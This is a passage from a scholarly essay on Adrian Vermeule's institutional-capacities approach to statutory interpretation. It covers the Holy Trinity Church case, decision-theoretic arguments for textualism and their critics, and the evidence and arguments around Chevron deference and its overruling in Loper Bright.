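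This is narrower than Komesar's question, but it is still about who decides, because a method of interpretation divides work between institutions. A judge with an awkward statute can apply the words as they stand, try to work out what the legislature wanted, or accept an agency's reading. If she applies the words, she leaves the legislature to fix any bad results, whereas if she looks for a purpose, she fixes some of them herself. Vermeule called the selection of a method "interpretive choice", a term Goradia (2025) still uses in an Australian law journal.

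### Why legal theory does not pick a method

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, discussed whether a law against letting blood in the streets applied to a doctor who bled a man who had collapsed there in a fit. Bleeding was then a normal treatment. Blackstone thought the law should not apply, because judges should avoid readings with absurd results.

Hardly anyone would want to punish the doctor, but Vermeule did not think this was enough to justify giving judges a general power to avoid absurd results, as Siegel (2007) explains in *Judicial Interpretation in the Cost-Benefit Crucible*. Judges would sometimes misuse the power, because a provision can look absurd to someone who has not understood its purpose. Lawyers and judges would spend time arguing about what counts as absurd, and people planning their affairs would have to allow for the chance that a court would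 not follow a law's words. Vermeule wanted to weigh these harms against the good that the power does for people like the doctor.

Vermeule and Cass Sunstein, a colleague at Chicago, turned this into a general argument in *Interpretation and Institutions* (2002), which a law review published the following year. They argued that the choice of interpretive method depends on institutional capacities and dynamic effects. Institutional capacities are the abilities and limits of those who must apply the method. Dynamic effects are the ways other actors change their behaviour in response to it. For example, legislators may draft statutes less carefully if they know that judges will repair them.

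Leal (2024), in *A utilidade do argumento das "capacidades institucionais"*, a Brazilian article on how useful the argument is, breaks it into parts that amount to a working method:

1. Choose a policy for a long run of cases rather than the best answer to one.
2. For each policy, estimate what it costs to reach decisions, how often they will be wrong and how much the mistakes will matter.
3. Base the estimates on evidence about actual judges, legislators and officials.
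4. Compare what the different institutions would achieve.
5. Where the ideal is out of reach, do not assume that the nearest thing to it is the best available.

The last step is the problem of the second best, which Kennedy had also used against Hart and Sacks. Leal sees the demand for evidence as the main advantage over Komesar's approach, which he thinks infers too much about institutions from their design.

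Sunstein and Vermeule thought that writers on interpretation had mostly skipped these steps and argued from theories of democracy, authority or meaning. Such theories rarely settle how judges should interpret statutes. Suppose two judges agree that in a democracy they should do what the legislature wanted. One reads committee reports to find out what that was. The other ignores the reports because she thinks they mislead her more often than they help. Whether the reports help is a question of fact, which the judges' shared theory doesn't answer. Theories of meaning have the same problem. Even if a statute means whatever the legislature intended, reading more may not bring a busy judge closer to that intention.

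People with different theories can also adopt the same method. A judge who believes that only the enacted words are law will ignore committee reports on principle, while one who cares about the legislature's intentions may ignore them because they are unreliable. Sunstein and Vermeule hoped for many agreements of this kind.

Theory is still needed, though, because nobody can count mistakes without deciding what a mistake is. A judge who wants to follow the legislature's intentions and a judge who wants just results could find different error rates in the same 100 rulings. The argument is therefore most convincing where one method does better on every plausible goal, and it helps less where the ranking of methods depends on the goal.

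### The charge against Hart and Sacks

Sunstein and Vermeule list Hart and Sacks among the writers who were blind to institutions, along with the philosophers Jeremy Bentham, H.L.A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin. This is surprising, because Hart and Sacks had built their whole scheme on what courts and legislatures "are good for". But on statutes, they told judges to presume a reasonable legislature and to fit each statute to the wider principles of the law. By Siegel's account, Vermeule objected that a judge can pick the wrong principle and then bend the rest of the law to match it.

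The charge is about half right. Hart and Sacks thought hard about a court's limits when they asked whether a court or a legislature should change the law. But once they had given judges the job of reading statutes, they described how a capable judge would do it and said little about how often an ordinary one would fail. Their own melon case shows why this omission matters. Judge Mahoney worked with the same statute and regulations in May and July 1948 but gave opposite answers on the buyer's damages. One of those answers was wrong, though he may have been right to change his mind.

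Vermeule made similar complaints about later writers such as William Eskridge, an editor of *The Legal Process*, who wanted judges to update old statutes as conditions change. In *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation and the Institutional Turn*, Vermeule credited Eskridge with refuting the idea that strict methods of interpretation follow from the concept of law itself. But that left open whether strict methods work better in practice. A judge with the power to update obsolete statutes can also update a useful one because he fails to notice its use, and Vermeule thought Eskridge had not asked which would happen more often.

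### The pastor from England

Vermeule's main evidence about judges' abilities came from one case, *Holy Trinity Church v. United States* (1892). In 1885 Congress made it illegal to bring "any alien" into the United States under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". Two years later the Church of the Holy Trinity in New York hired an English pastor, E. Walpole Warren, and the government sued the church for the penalty. The Supreme Court ruled for the church. Justice David Brewer accepted that the statute's words covered the pastor, but held that a statute need not apply to a case that is "not within its spirit" and that its makers did not mean to include (quoted in Chomsky 2000, *Unlocking the Mysteries of Holy Trinity*).

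Brewer gave several reasons, including the religious character of the American people. Vermeule was interested in another, the statute's legislative history, which is the record of its making in sources such as committee reports and debates. Brewer quoted a Senate committee that had considered the bill in 1884. Its members would have preferred the words "manual labor" and "manual service", but they left the bill unchanged because they expected courts to read it that way and wanted it to pass before the session ended. If the record stopped there, it would be strong evidence for the church.

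Vermeule went through the rest of the record in a 1998 article. The bill did not pass before the session ended. The Senate returned to it in February 1885 and amended it, but left "labor or service" unchanged. During the debate, one senator complained that the bill would cover artists, authors and other skilled people. Henry Blair, who was managing the bill in the Senate, answered that it would apply to such people if employers were likely to import them, and that perhaps it needed further amendment. So by the time senators voted, the committee's reason for leaving the wording alone no longer applied, and Blair no longer described the bill as limited to manual work.

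The error mattered beyond this case. Krishnakumar quotes Vermeule's judgement that the decision brought legislative history "to new prominence" by overturning the traditional rule against using a legislature's internal records. On Vermeule's reading, then, the judges misread these records in the same case that led other American judges to use them.

He took this as a sign of a general weakness. The legislative record of a major statute can run to hundreds of pages, written by people with different aims. Each side's lawyers pick out the passages that help them, and a judge with many other cases cannot easily tell whether a striking passage is typical. She is likely to read no further than a committee report, because it looks authoritative.

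Carol Chomsky studied the same statute and case and reached the opposite conclusion. In her view, a complete history shows that the Court was right about the Act and that legislative history is a sound guide to statutes. In 1891, before the Court ruled, Congress exempted ministers of religion, although not for cases already under way. Either side can cite this exemption. It may mean that legislators had never wanted to exclude pastors, but it may equally mean that the 1885 Act did cover them and that Congress could correct this without help from judges.

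The disagreement supports Vermeule's doubts about judges, because if two scholars with plenty of time cannot agree on what the record shows, a judge with a few days is unlikely to do better. But if the record is that hard to read, Vermeule cannot be so sure that Brewer misread it. Like Horowitz's studies, the case also cannot show how often courts go wrong, and Vermeule chose it because it was famous.

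Even an undoubted mistake could be a reason either to tell judges to stop reading legislative history or to tell them to read all of it. The better choice depends on how much time and money a fuller search takes and how many mistakes it prevents, and neither can be determined from a single case.

### One judge and all the judges

Even if someone found the best method of interpretation for the courts as a whole, an individual judge might be wrong to adopt it, because she controls only her own decisions. Vermeule (2005) argued in *The Judiciary Is a They, Not an It* that writers on interpretation overlook this and make two logical errors.

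The fallacy of division is to assume that what is right for a group must be right for each member. The world might be better if every nation disarmed, but it does not follow that one nation should disarm alone. Vermeule's legal example is a common argument for textualism, the method of following a statute's words and ignoring evidence of what legislators wanted. The argument is that judges who refuse to repair badly written statutes teach legislators to write better ones.

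Suppose legislators will start drafting carefully once nine in ten judges refuse to repair badly drafted statutes, but only four in ten refuse now. If one more judge refuses, drafting won't improve, and the people in her court will suffer bad results that she could have prevented. If eight or nine in ten already refused, her refusal might do enough good to justify those results. The right method for her therefore depends on what other judges do, and the advice "judges should be textualists" leaves this out.

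The same problem affects rules meant to make legislators think harder, such as the rule that courts will not read a statute in a way that raises constitutional doubts unless its words clearly require it. Legislators will not change how they work for a rule that some judges apply and others ignore. Vermeule doubted that judges could coordinate for long enough, since American judges have always disagreed about method and new ones keep arriving. He admitted that this was an informed impression and that nobody had done the research to settle it.

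The fallacy of composition is to assume that what is right for each member of a group is right for the group as a whole. It is sensible for one climber on Everest to give up the summit and look after the base camp, but not for the whole party to do so. A court may likewise benefit from having some judges who follow the words of the law closely and others who look to its purposes, because each kind notices what the other misses. If so, a new judge should ask which kind the court is short of, and a senator voting on a nominee should ask the same question, not only whether the nominee shares the senator's preferred theory.

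These points do not apply to a judge who believes that the Constitution requires her to use a certain method, since she would have to use it regardless of what her colleagues did. Vermeule replied that the Constitution contains very little about how to interpret legal texts.

If the best court has a mixture of judges, it is also odd for Vermeule to give every judge the same advice, as his book did a year later. He could reply that he is advising one judge at a time, in courts where most of the others will ignore the advice. But then the advice is for a small minority of judges, and its benefits would be correspondingly small.

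### When the freedom to override does harm

A power that nearly always looks helpful can do harm overall, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that judges who always follow the literal reading of the statute get a good result in 970 of 1,000 cases and a bad one in the other 30.

Now suppose judges can override the words when they think the result is bad. They fix 24 of the 30 bad results, but they also mistakenly override the words in some of the 970 cases where the literal reading was fine. Suppose also that each bad result does the same amount of harm.

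| Share of the 970 good readings that judges wrongly override | Wrong overrides | Bad results in total | Compared with following the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 16 | 14 fewer |
| 2% | 19 | 25 | 5 fewer |
| 2.5% | 24 | 30 | about the same |
| 3% | 29 | 35 | 5 more |
| 4% | 39 | 45 | 15 more |

The freedom does harm once judges wrongly override more than 24 of the 970 good readings, or about 2.5%. A judge who leaves 97% of the good readings alone and catches 80% of the bad ones sounds reliable, but more than half of her overrides would be mistakes. Good readings far outnumber bad ones, so even a low error rate among them produces many errors.

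The threshold depends on the assumptions. If a bad result that nobody fixes does three times as much harm as a wrong override, judges can get up to 7.4% of the good readings wrong before the freedom to override stops being worthwhile. If the two do equal harm, the threshold falls to just under 2% when arguing about overrides does as much harm as one bad result in every 200 cases.

The threshold rises most if judges consider an override only in some cases. Lawyers have no reason to attack the literal reading unless it hurts their client, and they will usually want a plausible argument. Suppose they ask for an override in only 100 of the 1,000 cases, including all 30 bad ones. Judges can then wrongly override the literal reading in at most 70 cases, and they would have to do so in more than a third of those to cancel the 24 they fix. This is a serious qualification, because judges deal mostly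 with disputes that somebody thought worth fighting over. But lawyers will ask for overrides more often once they learn that it sometimes works, and this dynamic effect pushes the threshold back down.

The calculation shows which numbers one would need to decide whether judges should follow the words, and that confidence in one's own judgement is a poor substitute for them. Nobody has these numbers for American courts, and that is the starting point of Vermeule's book.

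### From missing evidence to a rule

By 2006 Vermeule had concluded that judges would probably never get the evidence they need to choose between methods of interpretation, and they cannot put off their cases until it arrives. *Judging under Uncertainty* therefore treats interpretation as a decision under severe uncertainty and uses tools from decision theory, the study of how to choose without knowing what will happen.

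The main argument is about **decision costs**. Nobody knows whether legislative history brings judges closer to the right answer or takes them further away, but using it costs money, because lawyers have to search it and judges have to read what they find. If the benefit is as likely to be negative as positive, one may as well count it as zero, and the cost is then reason enough not to use legislative history.

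**Satisficing** is the economist Herbert Simon's word for taking an option that is good enough when searching for the best one would take too much time or effort. A judge who finds words that clearly answer the question can stop there.

In **worst-case reasoning**, someone who cannot estimate probabilities compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the least bad. The worst outcome of a strict method is a series of foolish results until the legislature amends the statute, while an ambitious method could at worst take judges a great deal of effort and leave the law both less accurate and less predictable.

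Vermeule used these tools to reach unusually strict advice for judges. When the words that directly apply are clear and specific, a judge should follow them. She should not consult legislative history, compare the words with other parts of the statute, or use the traditional maxims of interpretation called canons. When the words are unclear, she should accept the reading of the agency or other executive body in charge, without trying to find the best reading herself.

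Vermeule similarly advised judges to enforce the Constitution's clear and specific provisions and leave the vague ones to legislatures. He accepted that courts would then stop enforcing freedom of speech, due process and equal protection, and that judges would become rather humble officials with less interesting work.

Under this advice, the Church of the Holy Trinity would have had to pay, because "labor or service of any kind" is clear enough. The heir who murders for his inheritance would keep it until the legislature changed the statute. In the melon case, "rolling acceptance final" was unclear, so Judge Mahoney would have accepted the Department's view at once and would not have needed to write a second opinion.

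The pastor's case also gives a reason to doubt Vermeule's advice. Another section of the 1885 Act exempted professional actors, artists, lecturers and singers. An exemption for singers would be unnecessary if the Act covered only manual work, so it is good evidence that "labor or service" was meant broadly. A judge could find the exemption in a few minutes, but under Vermeule's method she would not use it for this purpose. The effort of research is a strong reason to ignore hundreds of pages of debates, but a weak reason to ignore the next page of the same statute.

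### Is the evidence really out of reach?

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and one of the writers Sunstein and Vermeule had criticised, answered their article in 2003. He had once advised judges to imagine how the enacting legislature would have handled the case before them, and later to look for the reading with the best consequences. Vermeule thought neither approach accounted for how badly judges might apply it.

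Posner's *Reply* called it "correct but obvious" that interpretation should take account of institutions and consequences, and denied that earlier scholars had neglected the point. He complained that Sunstein and Vermeule offered no feasible way to study the subject better. He argued that they demanded rigorous evidence from everyone else while praising strict interpretation and administrative agencies without any evidence of their own.

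Sunstein and Vermeule (2003), in *Interpretive Theory in Its Infancy*, replied that the disagreement was "more rhetorical than real". They said they had only identified what the choice of method depends on and some questions that research could answer, and had not recommended a method. They were confident that lawyers would know much more in twenty years.

That answer is fair for the article but much less useful for the book, which recommends a method. It also fits poorly with the book's starting point, because in 2003 Vermeule expected research to help, while in 2006 he doubted that the important evidence would ever be available. The two positions can be partly reconciled, since a judge has to decide a case with the knowledge available at the time, and the book's concluding chapter is titled "Interim Interpretive Theory". But if the advice is temporary, a court should be slow to dismantle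 constitutional rights because of it, since they would be hard to rebuild if research later showed the advice was wrong.

Some of the questions were also easier to study than Posner suggested. Researchers have since asked the people who draft statutes which methods they expect judges to use. Finding out whether a method leads to better decisions is much harder, because it requires an agreed measure of a good decision.

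### Known costs and unknown benefits

Jonathan Siegel, a law professor at George Washington University, challenged the book's cost argument. He accepted that nobody can measure precisely how much legislative history and similar tools help. But he questioned whether their costs are as "enormous" as Vermeule claimed, whether courts would avoid those costs by giving up the tools, and whether it makes sense to count the benefits as zero.

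The savings are doubtful for a reason Vermeule himself had given. If only some judges stop reading legislative history, lawyers still have to research it for the others. A lawyer preparing an appeal may not even know which judges will hear it. So a judge who follows the advice alone saves her own reading time, but most of the expense remains.

Siegel added that extra work elsewhere in the legal system could offset the time saved in court. For example, if judges stopped repairing statutes, legislators would have to spend more time anticipating odd cases or passing amendments afterwards.

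Siegel gave reasons to think that judges do some good when they go beyond the plain text. He thought they are better placed than legislators to spot cases where departing from the words is justified. A legislator in 1885 had to imagine whom the Act might affect, while Brewer had an actual pastor in front of him. Siegel also thought that courts are well placed to stop the executive from enlarging its own powers and to enforce constitutional limits on legislatures. Vermeule's advice would largely remove both checks. An agency has an obvious interest in reading its own statute broadly, and a legislature has an obvious interest in reading the limits on itself narrowly.

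These reasons rest on the design of institutions, so they are open to the objection that Vermeule made against everyone else, that features that should help judges may not help them much in practice. But Siegel doesn't need to prove much. Suppose that researching legislative history adds $20,000 to the cost of a case, and that a wrong decision does $2 million of harm on average. Over 1,000 cases the research costs $20 million, so it pays for itself if it prevents ten more mistakes than it causes. Someone who thinks it probably does that has good reason to keep using legislative history, even though she can't prove it.

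Knowing the costs but not the benefits is therefore not enough to support Vermeule's conclusion. He must also show that the expected benefit is close to zero, which does not follow from its being unknown. The *Holy Trinity* study is his best evidence that it might be, but it is one contested case.

### The rule for ignorance decides the case

The most damaging problem is that the result of Vermeule's decision rules depends on who has to produce the missing evidence. Vermeule in effect asks the defenders of legislative history to show that it helps, and they cannot. One could just as well ask its opponents to show that a practice courts have used for over a century does harm. They cannot do that either, so the same lack of evidence would then support letting courts keep using legislative history.

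Satisficing does not help with this, because a judge used to reading committee reports may think her present method is good enough. Worst-case reasoning depends on which disaster one has in mind. For an ordinary statute, Vermeule's comparison is plausible as long as the legislature fixes problems. Congress exempted ministers six years after the 1885 Act, but as Brandeis's news case showed, it can also leave a problem unfixed for decades.

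Worst-case reasoning seems to count against Vermeule on freedom of speech. If speech is left to the legislature, a majority could at worst silence its critics and so protect itself from losing the next election. Ely defended judicial review largely because of that danger. The worst outcome of judicial enforcement is also bad, since judges could block necessary laws for decades. Deciding which is worse requires a view of how likely legislators are to abuse their power and how well judges would stop them, but Vermeule's decision rules were supposed to let judges do without such institutional facts.

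Vermeule's advice may still be right, and his opponents have the same problem, since a judge who carries on as before also relies on a default that she cannot justify with evidence. But his conclusions depend more on his starting point than on the decision theory, so he needs a separate argument for that starting point. The cost of using legislative history is one such argument. It is reasonable where an interpretive tool is expensive and little is at stake in the case, but it is a weak reason to give up judicial protection of free speech.

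### A burden of proof

Later writers have used the idea more modestly. Leal accepts many of the criticisms, including that the necessary information is often missing and that courts tend to invoke institutional capacities without comparing institutions. He says the phrase became popular in Brazil, mostly as a reason for courts to defer to other branches. In a 2019 case, Luiz Fux, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, cited Vermeule for the view that courts are not the best body to decide polycentric questions with very complex effects. Fuller had said something close to this about adjudication in the 1950s, and the argument doesn't require evidence about Brazilian courts or regulators.

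Leal and Diego Arguelhes had earlier sorted such misuses into three kinds. Some are banal and only point out that practice differs from theory. Others are redundant, because they put a fashionable name on an old idea such as the separation of powers. The rest are absurd, because they confuse competence with authority and give a decision to the body that would make it best even though the law clearly gives it to another.

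Leal responds that the argument can still settle who has to prove what. He thinks it is most useful for technical regulation, where the facts are uncertain and the agency has solid technical support for its choice. Suppose a regulator limits a chemical in drinking water after reviewing the available studies, and a manufacturer sues. Under Leal's approach, the manufacturer would have to give the court some reason to think that judges could improve on the regulator's choice, not just show that another limit was also defensible. Leal adds that institutions can learn over time from having to make such comparative arguments.

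This version avoids much of the trouble with the book, because the judge does not need to know how good agencies are in general. She can look at whether this agency studied the problem, and an agency with no studies would have a weaker claim to her deference. The burden of proof still decides cases in which neither side can show much, but it now rests on something a court can check fairly easily. The approach helps less with a law against public protests, because the legislature is unlikely to have a technical file that shows whether the ban is justified.

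Vermeule later described textualism in less absolute terms. In *Two Versions of Textualism*, a post on the blog Ius et Iustitium, he rejected the belief that only the text is law, but distinguished it from the claim that some error-prone decision-makers do better if they stick to the text. He traced this claim to Thomas Aquinas, who thought it easier to find a few wise people to make laws than the many needed to judge each case well. Aquinas added that lawmakers have time to reflect, while judges must decide at once and may be swayed by love, hatred or greed.

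But Aquinas allowed exceptions. If a besieged city's law requires its gates to stay shut, and the enemy is chasing some of its defenders towards the walls, the guards should open the gates. Anyone may make such an exception in a sudden emergency, but otherwise only those in authority may. In the earlier calculation, this rule would keep some of the 24 good overrides, and it is meant to reduce the bad ones by limiting who may override and when. It may well be better than an unrestricted power to override or a complete ban. A judge usually has months to decide, so she can rarely claim to be in the guards' position. The important question, which Vermeule does not answer in his post, is therefore whether she counts as one of "those in authority".

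## 1984–2026: courts or agencies as interpreters of statutes

Vermeule thought that when a statute's words are unclear, judges should accept the reading of the agency that administers it. American federal judges had done roughly that since 1984, and they continued until the Supreme Court told them to stop in 2024. The arguments for the rule and for abolishing it both relied partly on claims about what judges and officials are good at. Researchers have tested some of these claims, so the dispute helps show how far evidence can settle such questions.

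### The bubble over the factory

In *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984), the Supreme Court had to decide what counts as a "stationary source" of air pollution. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified major sources in states that had missed national air standards. In 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let those states treat a whole plant as one source, as though a bubble covered it. A company then needed no permit for a new boiler that emitted 100 tons a year if the company cut 100 tons elsewhere in the plant. An appeals court rejected the rule, reasoning that Congress had wanted the permits to improve the air, not just keep it from getting worse.

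Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for all six justices who took part, reversed that ruling. He told judges to review an agency's reading of its own statute in two steps:

1. If Congress has answered the precise question, enforce its answer, whatever the agency thinks.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous on the question, accept any permissible answer from the agency, even if the court would have chosen another.

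Stevens found no sign that Congress had considered the bubble concept, so the Court deferred to the EPA. Judge Mahoney had deferred to the Department of Agriculture in much the same way in the 1948 melon case, but *Chevron* made this kind of deference a general rule.

Stevens gave two main reasons for deferring to agencies. Judges "are not experts in the field", he wrote in a passage that the National Constitution Center reproduces, and they belong to neither political branch. Agency officials have the expertise and answer to a president who answers to voters.

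These reasons do not always support the same result. In 1980 the EPA had ruled out the bubble for states with poor air. It reversed that decision after a new administration took office in 1981. Accountability is a good reason to accept the new reading, because voters had chosen a president with different priorities, but expertise is a weaker one, since the agency had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier.

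### Vermeule's case for more deference

In *Law's Abnegation* (2016), Vermeule argued that American courts had given up most of their power over agencies voluntarily and for good legal reasons. In his account, judges who thought seriously about their own limits kept concluding that officials were better placed to decide. He defended deference to agencies on what statutes mean, how far an agency's own powers extend, what procedures it should follow and what it should do when the evidence doesn't settle a question.

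Suppose the studies of a chemical support any limit between 5 and 10 parts per billion, and the agency picks 7. If a court demands a reason for choosing 7 over 8, nobody can give one. But the agency has a good reason to pick some number, and Vermeule thought that should satisfy judges. In *Judging under Uncertainty* he had asked how judges should decide without knowing the consequences, and here he allowed officials to decide under the same uncertainty.

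The argument works well for the chemical but much less well for the limits of an agency's own powers, because expertise in chemicals does not make officials impartial about how much authority they should have. The book also described a long trend towards deference just as the trend was ending. The Supreme Court last deferred to an agency under *Chevron* in 2016, the year the book appeared.

### What win rates can show

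*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker 2017) studied 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeal courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in decisions citing *Chevron*. Agencies won 71% of the time overall. They won about 77% of the time when judges applied the *Chevron* test, nearly 25 percentage points more than when judges did not apply it. Courts that stopped at the test's first step sided with the agency in 39% of cases, while courts that reached the second step did so in 94%.

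Judges had some choice about when to apply *Chevron*, and some or all of the 25-point gap may reflect that choice rather than deference. A gap that large could arise even if the test had no effect and agencies would have won 710 of 1,000 cases anyway, as long as judges tended to leave *Chevron* out when they had already decided against the agency. For example, if agencies lost 175 of the 770 cases in which judges applied it and 115 of the 230 in which they did not, the win rates would be 77% and 50%, a gap of 27 points. *Chevron* also applied mainly to rules and decisions that agencies had made through formal procedures, and officials probably prepared those more carefully than their informal guidance.

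A stable win rate can also hide greater leniency by judges, because an agency that expects deference may try bolder readings. In a survey of agency rule drafters by Christopher Walker, who co-wrote the win-rate study, about two in five agreed that agencies interpret statutes more aggressively when they are confident of *Chevron* deference, and about as many again somewhat agreed. Walker's *Inside Agency Statutory Interpretation* also reported that 90% of the drafters said they used *Chevron* to interpret statutes, compared with 39% for dictionaries.

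*Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) covered a much longer period. Stiglitz used language models trained on lawyers' annotations to analyse about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the appeal courts. He concluded that shifts in deference doctrine had not substantially changed how agencies fared in court. He suggests that researchers instead study how much judges can handle, for example by looking at what happened when Congress paid for more judges or law clerks. This is close to Komesar's point about the small scale of courts.

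None of these figures shows whether courts or agencies decide better. Whether the officials' 77% win rate is too high or too low depends on how often they were right, and nobody has an independent list of the right answers.

### What drafters and judges said

*Chevron* came to rest on a presumption that Congress wants the agency to resolve the doubt when it leaves a statute unclear. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) asked 171 questions of 137 congressional staff who write statutes, drawn from both parties, both chambers and several committees. More than four in five knew *Chevron* by name. About nine in ten said that one reason statutes are left unclear is to let an agency decide. But only 28% expected agencies to fill gaps on major policy questions.

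The survey supports the presumption more strongly for details than for large questions. It does not show what share of ambiguities Congress leaves on purpose, because a drafter who has delegated this way once could truthfully give the same answer as one who does it every week.

The evidence is also partly circular. Gluck and Bressman call *Chevron* a "feedback canon", a rule that drafters use because they know that courts use it. This is good evidence that courts' interpretive rules influence how Congress drafts statutes. But if drafters left gaps for agencies because judges would defer, that practice cannot show that judges were right to defer. Drafters might have adjusted to a different rule instead.

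Manning (2015), a law professor who doubts that a legislature has a single intention, found the survey illuminating but kept his doubts. He has a point, since the staff who draft a bill are not the members who vote on it. The survey is still relevant to Vermeule's question about capacities, because it shows whether the messages judges think they are sending reach the people who write the laws.

Abbe Gluck and former judge Richard Posner interviewed 42 federal appellate judges for a 2018 article. Most of the judges combined several methods of interpretation, though younger judges tended to favour firmer rules. Quite a few were sceptical of *Chevron*, especially those who sat outside Washington, according to Jonathan Adler's account on The Volokh Conspiracy. The interviews support Vermeule's doubt that judges will coordinate on one method. But judges may not decide cases the way they say they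 do, and the interviews provide little evidence of how well they decide them.

### Loper Bright: who is good at ambiguity?

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the case that ended *Chevron*, concerned a National Marine Fisheries Service rule that required some herring boats to pay for the observers who monitored their catch. The agency estimated the cost at up to about $710 a day. The statute allowed the agency to require observers but did not clearly specify who should pay for them on these boats. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six justices that courts must use their own judgement on such questions. Justice Elena Kagan dissented.

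Their arguments concern authority and legitimacy as well as competence:

| | Roberts | Kagan |
|---|---|---|
| Authority under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 | Courts must decide "all relevant questions of law", and the Act sets no deferential standard for them | The Act sets no standard at all for reading statutes, and courts often deferred when Congress passed it |
| What Congress wants | Many ambiguities are accidents, so they do not show a wish to delegate | Congress knows that gaps will appear and would usually prefer an agency to fill them |
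| Competence | Resolving ambiguity is the special skill of judges, who can also learn from the agency's arguments | Once legal tools run out, the answer takes science, experience of the programme or a policy choice |
| Legitimacy | Judges are independent and should interpret law without regard to policy preferences | Officials answer to an elected president, and judges do not |

The argument about the 1946 Act could be enough to decide the case, because if Congress told judges to decide legal questions without deference, they must do so even if officials would decide them better. Kagan quoted Vermeule's view that this part of the Act is "generally indeterminate" on deference. On her reading, the statute leaves room for a choice, and competence is a good basis for making it.

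Roberts wrote that "agencies have no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities. Courts do." Kagan called this malarkey and gave examples of questions that a dictionary does little to answer. The Food and Drug Administration regulates any "protein" as a biological product, so someone has to decide when a chain of amino acids is long or orderly enough to count as a protein. The Endangered Species Act protects a "distinct" population of animals, which raises the question of whether Washington State's western grey squirrels are distinct because they live apart from others of their species, even if their genes hardly differ.

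Roberts reasonably answered that judges can learn from experts without being bound by them. The agency can explain the biology in its brief, and under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a court gives the agency's view as much weight as its reasoning deserves. Expertise is therefore a reason to hear the agency, but giving it the final word requires a further argument. Kagan could argue that a judge who cannot follow the biology will also struggle to tell a good brief from a bad one.

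Kagan's example of the Grand Canyon is harder for Roberts. Congress told officials to restore the park's "natural quiet" by reducing aircraft noise. Someone has to choose how many flights to allow and at what hours, and acoustics can't settle how much business pilots should lose to give hikers more peace. In Hart and Sacks's scheme, this choice is free adaptation, which they would have kept away from judges. Roberts believed that every statute has a single best meaning, which judges can find with enough work. If he is right, no policy choice remains. Kennedy had doubted that reasoned elaboration could settle questions without such choices, and a survey of judges could not show whether he was right.

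The herring boats, however, are a poor example for Kagan. Deciding who should pay for an observer doesn't require marine biology, yet *Chevron* applied to that question just as it applied to the one about squirrels. A rule that deferred to agencies only on technical questions would have fitted her examples better, although courts would then have had to argue about which questions were technical.

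Both opinions come close to single-institution analysis. Kagan compares FDA scientists with judges who have never heard of an amino acid polymer, but a political appointee may decide the agency's final reading. Roberts describes judges using every available tool but does not estimate how often they get complicated programmes wrong. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch points out that the Court had decided highly complex cases since 2016 without deferring to agencies. This shows that the Court could reach decisions without deference, but it doesn't establish that those decisions were good, and lower courts have far more cases to get through.

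### The facts the justices argued about

Kagan cited *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics*, by Barnett, Boyd and Walker, for the finding that *Chevron* restrained partisanship and made judges agree more often. Roberts replied that this was hardly surprising, since *Chevron*'s second step requires judges to let the agency win. He is right that such agreement does not show that judges can identify ambiguity reliably, but it is still useful for people in similar positions to get similar results whichever judges they draw.

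The restraint was only partial. Miles and Sunstein's *Do Judges Make Regulatory Policy?* (2006) found that judges' political convictions affected their votes even under *Chevron*. More recently, Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests* reported that the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, won 62% of its cases before panels of only Republican appointees. That was nearly 30% lower than its win rate before panels of only Democratic appointees.

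The majority also complained that *Chevron* let agencies keep changing the law. In *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, Bressman and Stack (2025) followed two decades of regulations that the D.C. Circuit had upheld under *Chevron* and found that agencies seldom reversed them. This is good evidence against the claim of constant reversals, but it does not cover interpretations that never reached that court. Even a few reversals can also be expensive for an industry that has built its plants around the old rule.

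Roberts also objected that a presumption about Congress is useful only if it matches reality. Gluck (2024), in *Overruling Chevron*, replied that most of the Court's other rules of interpretation do not match how Congress drafts either. If a poor match is a reason to drop a rule, judges would lose many of the tools Roberts said they were specially skilled in using. Kagan noted that drafters knew about *Chevron* and that she could find only two statutes in forty years that opted out of it. But Congress's silence is weak evidence that it agreed, as it was after *Griggs*.

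### The deference that remains

*Loper Bright* is still the governing decision in late 2026. It leaves more room for agencies than the word "overruled" suggests, and a judge who follows it works roughly like this:

1. Find the best reading of the statute, giving the agency's view more weight if it is long-standing, consistent and based on facts within its expertise.
2. Ask whether that best reading gives the agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term or by using a word such as "appropriate".
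3. If it does, fix the limits of the discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them.
4. Review findings of fact and choices of policy deferentially, as the 1946 Act requires.

Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*, including the one on bubbles, also remain in force.

In *Chevron by Any Other Name*, an essay published on the day of the ruling, Vermeule argued that the discretion in the second step would let judges bring back much of the old deference by finding that a statute had delegated the choice to the agency. The phrase "natural quiet", one of Kagan's examples, could easily qualify as such a delegation, and perhaps "distinct" could too. Roberts quoted Sunstein's 1989 statement that an ambiguity is not a delegation, while Kagan, in dissent, quoted his 2019 prediction that without *Chevron*, judges' policy preferences would play "a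 far greater role".

In May 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that agencies still deserve "substantial deference" on what an environmental report should cover, as Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) explains. A federal board had produced a report of about 3,600 pages before approving an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Court rejected an appeal court's finding that the report was inadequate because it included too little about the extra drilling and refining that the line might cause.

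Glicksman (2025) saw a conflict between the Court's enthusiasm for deference in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* and its hostility to deference a year earlier. The two rulings are consistent on authority, because the 1946 Act treats legal questions differently from judgements of fact and policy. They are less consistent on competence, because deciding whether a refinery's smoke is too remote to include in a report about a railway resembles deciding whether a squirrel population is distinct enough to protect. Both decisions require applying a loose legal standard to technical facts. The board also had an interest in its own report being judged adequate, which is a reason for courts to check it more closely.

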